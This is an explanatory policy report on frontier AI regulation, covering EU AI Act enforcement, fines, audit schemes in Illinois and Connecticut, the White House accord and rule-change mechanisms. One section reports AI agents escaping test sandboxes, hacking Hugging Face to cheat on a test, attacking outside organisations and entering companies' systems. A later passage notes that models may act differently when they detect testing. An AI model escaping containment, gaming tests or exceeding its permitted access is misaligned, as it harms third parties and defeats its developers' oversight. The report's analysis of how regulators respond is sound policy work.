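Only new models got a single year without enforcement. The European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that models already on the market get two years, so enforcement against them starts in August 2027. During the first year, companies still had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models and manage the risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* points out, but they couldn't be fined for failing to.

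Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to fix problems. It can also make a provider restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU's enforcement procedure is more precise than the duties it enforces. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 and sets out how providers give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how proceedings open and close. A company facing a fine can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, and the Commission has to act within limitation periods. The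 regulation doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity, but developers can learn from it how a dispute over that duty would proceed.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €40 billion:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The EU's figure is about eleven days of the firm's sales. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about thirteen minutes of sales, if a euro and a dollar are treated as equal. The state would have to prove 1,200 violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the EU's figure.

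The two maximums come closer together for smaller companies. At a turnover of €500 million, 3% is exactly €15 million, or fifteen times California's limit for one violation. Below that turnover, the EU's maximum stays at €15 million, while California's fines no longer apply because the company isn't a large developer. A start-up with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined more than a year's turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so this is unlikely, but nervous investors will still take the possibility into account.

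A company can also be fined without breaking any safety duty, if it breaks procedural rules that are easy to understand and quite easy to obey. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model among the grounds for a fine. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to decide in advance who will answer the Commission and who will check the answers.

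The Commission has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández reports in Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

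The Commission gets some outside help. Anthropic has offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. The panel of independent scientists that can prompt the Commission to designate a model can also prompt it to request information or evaluate a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel's members can send such an alert. Even with this help, the Commission's small team can investigate only a few companies closely, and its choice of cases will strongly influence what the broad duties mean in practice.

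### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found supervision "very cooperative" in the year before enforcement began. The new letters were titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated their significance. They showed that the office now expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

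On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). That is nearly one company for each member of the AI Office's safety staff. Soares reports that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release, and that the Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Not every provider received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained that officials had already been in close contact with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

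A request for information is a preliminary step and doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. But its questions show companies which parts of a very general law the regulator cares about first. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, so it no longer depends entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

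### Agents that left their test environments

The hardest cases began before the Commission could enforce anything. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July.

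Other incidents emerged later. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise. Soares also reports that the Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

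The two companies under inquiry had volunteered documents about the July disclosures, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that one of the European Commission's topics was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control. The experts worried that the leading developers' security was inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported.

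The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It wants to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so signing evidently doesn't prevent the Commission from scrutinizing a company after a serious incident. It may even give the Commission more to examine, because signatories have committed to reassess risks after such incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies kept these commitments. He was less confident about taking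 models off the market, because a company can say it has shut down the model involved and now uses a different one.

### Whether the research exemption covers the escapes

The companies have a strong legal defence. Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's analysis of the Act, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy association IAPP, points out a similar exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks these words settle the matter. In comments to Euronews included in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he said that legislators had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer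 had put into service.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main pre-training run. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because the risks a provider must reduce include those that come from a model's development. If the duties applied only from release, the reference to development would have much less effect, and a developer could create a danger first and assess it afterwards.

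But a Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This is a sensible place to draw a line, but the line is hard to find in Article 2(8), which depends on what the developer was doing, not on what resulted. The closest provision is a sentence that excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escaped from a laboratory against its developer's wishes doesn't fit that definition well, even though it reached real-world conditions.

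The Commission's line also makes enforcement depend on luck. Suppose two developers run the same risky test with equally poor safeguards. One agent escapes to a platform with European customers, and the other to a small company in Texas. Only the first developer would face enforcement, though neither could have known beforehand where its agent would go, so developers can't plan their tests around the line.

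The Commission may be able to avoid this problem if OpenAI was already selling one of the two models, its flagship Sol, in the EU when it ran the tests. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market. According to Euronews, however, the incidents happened before the models were released in the EU.

The other possibility is internal use. Andrš points to OpenAI's finding that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So it could matter a great deal whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for ordinary work or only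 testing it. Even then, the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use "in the Union", and much of OpenAI's research takes place in California.

More than six months before OpenAI's disclosure, Pistillo (2025) examined four ways the Act might cover internally deployed models, and the objections to each, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the difficulty of covering these models to the Act's design as a product law, built on the idea of placing something on the market.

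The Code could not have prevented this dispute. It can specify how many days a company has to report a breach, but neither the Code nor guidelines can extend the Act to activity that the Act excludes. The EU's courts will settle the question only if somebody brings a case, and the Commission would probably first have to investigate, reach a decision and face an appeal. That can take years. The Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice did not give its final judgment until 2024. The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for breaches that ended before its powers began, although they couldn't use that defence for a misleading answer in October.

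The uncertainty probably won't hold back much investment. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU, and neither could realistically stop testing new models for several years while it waited for a judgment. They can more easily behave as if the Act applied, by containing their agents properly and reporting any escapes. They should be doing most of that work anyway, and for a company with €40 billion in sales, the extra paperwork would cost very little compared with a possible fine of €1.2 billion.

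## Outside testing and audits

California relies mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, and the European Commission has few staff to check what developers tell it. Independent checks of developers' claims could make both laws more effective. There are four main ways to arrange them. Under voluntary government testing, a developer lets officials test a model before release. Under external evaluation, the developer appoints outside experts to test the model. A mandatory audit requires the developer to have an outsider check whether it has followed the law and its own safety framework. Pre-release approval would keep a model off the market until an authority approved it.

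Testing and auditing are different jobs. A tester might try to get the model to help with a cyberattack. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results honestly and acted on them, which may not require using the model at all.

| Arrangement | Main example | Who checks | When | Against what | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | US testing agreements and the order of June 2026 | Government experts | Before release | National security concerns | No |
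| External evaluation | EU Code of Practice | Experts the developer appoints | Mainly before release | The developer's own risk criteria | No, though the developer has promised not to go ahead if the model fails |
| Mandatory audit | Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The developer's framework and the statute | No |
| Pre-release approval | None in the American or EU laws on frontier models | A public authority, or a private body acting for it | Before release | A standard that somebody would have to write | Yes |

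### Voluntary government testing

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US AI Safety Institute. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CSIS reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Under these agreements, CAISI assesses each model's capabilities and their national security implications before public release. Both CAISI and Britain's AISI depend on developers' consent.

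The White House considered going further after Anthropic's Mythos appeared. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", which would have been close to pre-release approval. The order of 2 June was much weaker. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers can give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the agencies can't approve or block a launch. The order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where willing companies could help find and fix software vulnerabilities (CGTN, 2026).

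Officials reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days, confidentiality terms and a classified threshold. A company outside the discussions may therefore be unable to find out whether officials would want to see its next model. This uncertainty matters less than it would under a compulsory scheme, because nobody can fine the company for guessing wrong.

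Government testers have access to secret information about weapons and foreign hackers, which private testers mostly lack. Voluntary government testing is also cheap and quick to set up. But a developer can decline to take part or ignore what the testers find. Officials also have other powers, including the export controls they imposed on Mythos and Fable ten days after the order. A developer might reasonably worry that showing officials a powerful model makes such controls more likely, and the scheme would fail if many developers thought that way.

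### Evaluators appointed by the developer

The EU AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but the Code of Practice does for companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter. These companies must have qualified independent evaluators examine a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been properly assessed. This avoids repeating expensive tests on every minor variant. The second is when the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early enough but couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

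The exception for failed searches is realistic. Few people can judge whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and some of those who can already work for the developers. But the exception also gives a company that doesn't want outside testers a reason to be choosy about their qualifications, though the Commission could object to a half-hearted search. The Code is fairly predictable for a developer that wants outside testing, because the developer can start looking for testers months before the release.

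### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to make large frontier developers hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. The law firm compares the requirement with the audits in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but it isn't close to passing.

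The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The developer must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, which Wilson Sonsini notes includes unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. This improves on California's law, under which outsiders see only what the company leaves unredacted.

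The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer complied and includes recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the report, within 30 days of receiving it.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, says it covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On that narrower reading, an auditor might have no duty to check whether the company reported its incidents on time. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves the auditor to decide how much a lapse matters.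 One late update to a framework probably wouldn't count as a failure and one release in breach of a promised limit probably would, but many lapses between these would be harder to judge.

The audit also can't fix a weak framework. In the earlier biological weapon example, an Illinois auditor should report the developer that broke its promise to withhold the model, but could find that the developer with the vaguer promise had kept it.

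An annual audit is slow for this industry. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor reports the following January, a newer model may already have replaced it. Annual audits are therefore better for checking whether a company's safety work is generally reliable than for catching one dangerous model.

### Licensed verifiers in Virginia and Connecticut

Under a system of independent verification organisations, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses competing private verifiers to work out how to test for them. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the idea, argues that this makes up for governments' lack of technical staff and lets the tests change faster than a statute could. If the law requires developers to get a verifier's certificate before release, the certificate is a form of pre-release approval, whereas an optional certificate is closer to a quality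 mark.

Virginia hasn't licensed anyone yet, and its act only orders a state commission to study whether the licensing framework is feasible, with a report due on 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable ways of determining risk are available. Another version of the bill would have had the state's information technology agency issue the licences (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the framework through legislation.

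Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a consumer protection act, went further by setting up a voluntary pilot programme from October 2027 to March 2031. The programme covers AI models in general, not just frontier ones, and harms including injury, property damage and loss of privacy.

A would-be verifier applies to the state's Department of Consumer Protection. In its application, the verifier names the harms it wants to prevent and, for each risk, proposes a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. It also describes its audit methods, its staff's qualifications, its policies on conflicts of interest and what it will do when a model falls short. The department can approve up to five verifiers. Each verifier must report to the department annually and reassess any model that has changed materially, for instance through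 new training data or a new use.

A verifier might, for example, certify that a medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. The certificate would cover only that risk. The applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom therefore overstates the state's role when it says that models have to meet standards "set by the state". If two approved verifiers worked in the same field, a developer could choose the one with the easier target.

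A developer that passes can use its certificate as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage within the certificate's scope. It loses this benefit if it was reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The benefit falls well short of a safe harbour, because the act excludes the certificate from the state Attorney General's enforcement cases and juries can give it as little weight as they like.

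The department's commissioner can withdraw approval from a verifier if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a serious flaw in that process leads to a certified model causing the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about fifteen months after the pilot can begin. That may be long enough to see whether developers sign up, but it is hardly long enough for rare harms to appear. The federal FRONTIER Act would rely much more heavily on licensed verifiers, with far less experience to go on than this timetable suggests.

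### When the audited company pays

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the statute bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

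Suppose an auditor expects $3 million in future profit from a client that would go elsewhere after a bad report. Hiding a serious failure would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business if anyone found out. Then

$3 million ÷ $20 million = 15%

so honesty pays only if the chance of being found out is above 15%. A whistleblower or a journalist might well expose a false statement about incident reports. Poor safeguards against a biological attack could stay hidden until somebody attempted one, and the chance of that in any given year may be far below 15%. Connecticut's power to remove a verifier after harm has occurred is therefore a weak deterrent for the rarest dangers.

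The small number of frontier developers makes auditors more dependent on each client. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can lose one with little effect on its revenue, but a specialist with five frontier developers as clients would lose a fifth of its business if one left. On the other hand, a developer can't easily replace a specialist if there are only three in the country.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects their honesty comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had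 somebody else recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

Illinois could copy much of this. The state could collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditor itself and have a second team redo part of the work. In the example above, rechecking one audit in five would raise the chance of exposure to 20% if the second team always found the failure, enough that the auditor would do better by reporting honestly. Such a system would be harder to run than Gujarat's, since measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging a frontier model's safeguards, and a state might struggle to find a second team.

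An auditor can also be too strict. If it fears being blamed for a disaster, it may ask for tests and paperwork that do little for safety, and the developer will find it awkward to refuse.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

Some developers will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the pledges were described as "morally binding", which means they are not legally binding.

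The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each board will "aim" to meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as several did during tests this year.

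Oddly, each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. An auditor that spends January helping to write those standards would later be checking its own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a board could review compliance before it has any audit results.

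Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do audits, but the question is a good one. Connecticut at least has an official who can remove a bad verifier. The accord could still be useful practice. If the companies let their auditors publish what they could and couldn't check, Illinois would know much more by 2028 about what to ask for.

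### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

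The wait would apply to the model's use in AI development, not to its sale. A dangerous model used that way could do harm without ever reaching a customer, and each model may speed up the development of the next. The power to block training would apply even earlier. As with pre-release approval, an official could say no, but the company would find out before it had spent all the money.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors. Shortly before the June order, Sacks had written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN reported.

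The charge that outside testing favors large developers is plausible. If testing cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 2%. The leading developers would also be natural advisers on the tests, since they know the most about them, and they might recommend tests their own models pass.

Defenders of the plan can answer that it is aimed at frontier developers, and that a start-up building an app on somebody else's model would have nothing to test. The wait would also hurt whoever is ahead, because a leader that can't use its best model in research for 90 days gives its rivals time to catch up. A leader would therefore have little reason to lobby for it. Whether the plan favours the current leaders depends heavily on whether their rivals would face the same wait when they reached the same level.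 If they would, the defenders' answer is weaker, because the ranking would stay roughly as it was.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the slowdown that Amodei called for in September. These competitors would have been unlikely to back the idea if it mainly served Anthropic, though someone who shares Sacks's suspicion will see the established companies agreeing not to compete too hard.

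A rule that serves a company's interests may still be good, and the suspicion that regulation will serve the big companies applies at least as well to the accord. Under the accord, developers choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and the government can't punish them for failing to meet those standards. The remedy is to have someone other than the companies pay the testers and choose the tests.

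### Audits without agreed measurements

Financial auditors can refer to detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop. Illinois borrows a phrase from financial auditing when it tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough.

For common harms, measurement is mostly a matter of effort. Take the medical chatbot that must give a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* independent tests would be

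(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

If a model's failure rate were exactly at a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. A verifier that runs that many tests and sees no failures can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below the limit, as long as the test questions resemble what patients ask. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100 million with the same confidence would take about 300 million tests.

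Testers assess the risk of catastrophe by looking for dangerous abilities. They cannot measure it by counting how often a model fails on a sample of questions, because one failure would be too many and attackers would choose their questions carefully. Testers might instead give the model to some volunteers but not others, then compare how well the two groups do at a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Competent people disagree about how to judge from the result what real attackers could do. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

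An audit can give a developer good certainty about facts, such as whether it ran every test in its framework before release and kept its model weights where it said it would. It gives much less certainty about whether those tests and protections were adequate. A favourable opinion on adequacy is one auditor's judgment in one year. The next year's auditor may disagree, and a court hearing a case after a disaster wouldn't have to agree with either of them.

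For now, this favours narrow audits of specific promises and makes the wording of safety frameworks more important. SB 1047's requirement, since dropped, that a protocol be detailed enough for an outsider to check would have given auditors something definite to work with. Auditors who must judge adequacy before anybody agrees how to measure it will tend either to approve whatever is common in the industry or to hedge so heavily that nobody learns much.

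There is a case for starting audits before the measurements are mature. Waiting could take a very long time, and auditing standards develop partly through auditors doing the work and arguing about it. An early audit probably does more good if a poor result leads to corrections before fines.

### What a review deadline would add

If a government required a review before release, developers would want to know how long it would take. Suppose an open-ended review is equally likely to take 20 days or 100, an average of 60, while a fixed review always takes 75. The fixed review has a higher compliance burden because it is slower on average, but the developer can plan its launch around it. Under the open-ended review, a developer that rents $1 million a day of computing for new customers from day 20 will waste $80 million if the review ends on day 100. If it waits until day 100 to rent, it may lose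 80 days of sales.

The length of the delay still matters. For a model that spends six months at the frontier, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of that time and a 90-day delay about half. Testers could shorten the delay by working alongside the developer's staff before the model is finished, as the Code's evaluators can.

Legislators would have to decide what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the developer can then release the model, it has a reliable latest date, but an understaffed agency will let some models through unexamined. If the release stays blocked, the developer still can't be sure when it will be allowed to go ahead. American merger law is a compromise between the two. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. An AI agency with the same power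 would probably use it on the most capable models, whose developers most want a firm date.

With a deadline, a developer knows when it will get an answer, but to predict the answer it also has to know the tests. The agency could publish them each year and promise not to change them for any model already in training, so that a company could check its chances before spending most of the money. Developers would then train their models to pass those tests, so the agency would have to keep some tests secret to find out whether a model was safe or had only been trained to pass the published ones.

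## Changing the rules after they are passed

A promise not to change the tests for a model already in training protects a developer for a few months. A data centre takes much longer to pay for itself, and a frontier AI law will probably need amending in that time. If the law is easy to amend, a company can't rely on the version it read before it invested, but a law that is hard to amend goes out of date, as a compute threshold does when ordinary models start to pass it. Legislators can ease this conflict by deciding in advance who may change a rule, in which direction and with how much notice.

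### Who can move a threshold

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A developer may therefore get only about three months' formal warning of a change.

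A company with a model slightly above the 10^25 threshold has spent more than a year not knowing whether its heavier duties are temporary. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

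Only the California Legislature can update the definitions in SB 53. An early version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that provision, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Most Californian statutes take effect in the January after they pass, so the first recommendations will probably not change anyone's duties before 2028. This gives developers ample warning, but the Legislature can also ignore the recommendations. It may need them, since it acknowledges in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future.

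Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the thresholds could only go up. A Commerce Department official would review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and the official could only raise it. Developers could be confident for years about whether the law covered them, but the bill gives them much less certainty about what they would have to do. The same official would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them without the 180-day guarantee, so developers could face new demands each year.

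| Rule | Who can change it | Warning | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | About three months | Up or down |
| Definitions in SB 53 | The California Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Usually until the following January | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act thresholds | A Commerce Department official | At least 180 days | Up only |
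| FRONTIER Act framework requirements | The same official | Public consultation, but no 180-day guarantee | Stricter or looser |

### Expiry dates and grace periods

Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider it. The effect on companies depends on what happens if the rule lapses. When one of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders lapsed, for instance, the developer would be free of its restrictions. The draft Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, has a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If that clause lapsed, developers would again face state laws on how they build models. A company planning a five-year project would have to allow for that, and towards the end of the third year it would have a good reason to wait to see whether the clause was renewed.

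The Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it may never expire. The Commission must report on the power nine months before the five years end.

A grace period protects people who acted under the old rules. The AI Act includes a broad grace period for "high-risk" systems, its term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and in certain regulated products. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling others of the same design. This is very predictable for sellers, but it also rewards companies for launching just before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would make the system safer. Providers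 and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU has already had to amend the AI Act once. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission wanted to postpone both until it decided that technical standards or other help with compliance was available. Companies would then have had six or twelve months to prepare.

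If the start date had depended on an official decision, companies could not have known it in advance, although the proposal did include final dates by which the rules would start regardless. In March 2026 the European Parliament's committees voted by 101 to 9 for fixed dates instead, because they thought a floating date would create unacceptable uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The first round of talks between the institutions failed (Böcker and Strehlau, *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus*, 2026), but negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May.

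The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the original deadline. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

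Providers of general-purpose models got no such delay. Their duties under Articles 53 and 55 did not change, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August as planned. The only change to this part of the Act is that the Commission no longer approves codes of practice through a formal legal act, though it must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The existing Code of Practice probably helps explain why these duties were not delayed. Model providers also lacked harmonised standards, but the Code gave them a detailed substitute, which companies with high-risk systems did not have.

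The package also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Companies had a little over four months between publication and the start of the ban. Legislators who reopen a law to relax it can also tighten it, so a company that lobbies for simplification risks getting stricter rules.

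The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for certain areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and law enforcement. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day.

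This should make supervision more predictable for a frontier developer that sells its own chatbot, because it will deal with one regulator instead of several national ones. One odd result is that the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's similar tool built on the same model. The Commission estimated that its original version of the changes would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. Under the final regulation, the office is to have "adequate resources", but the amount will be set in the annual budget.

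### The argument over delay

Industry argued for delay because the standards were missing. The Act sets out broad requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and companies expected standards to turn these into specific tests. Without them, a company could spend heavily on its own interpretation and then find that the finished standard required something else. Governments were also late in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products. A company whose product needed an outside assessment might have missed the deadline through no fault of its own, because nobody was available to carry it out.

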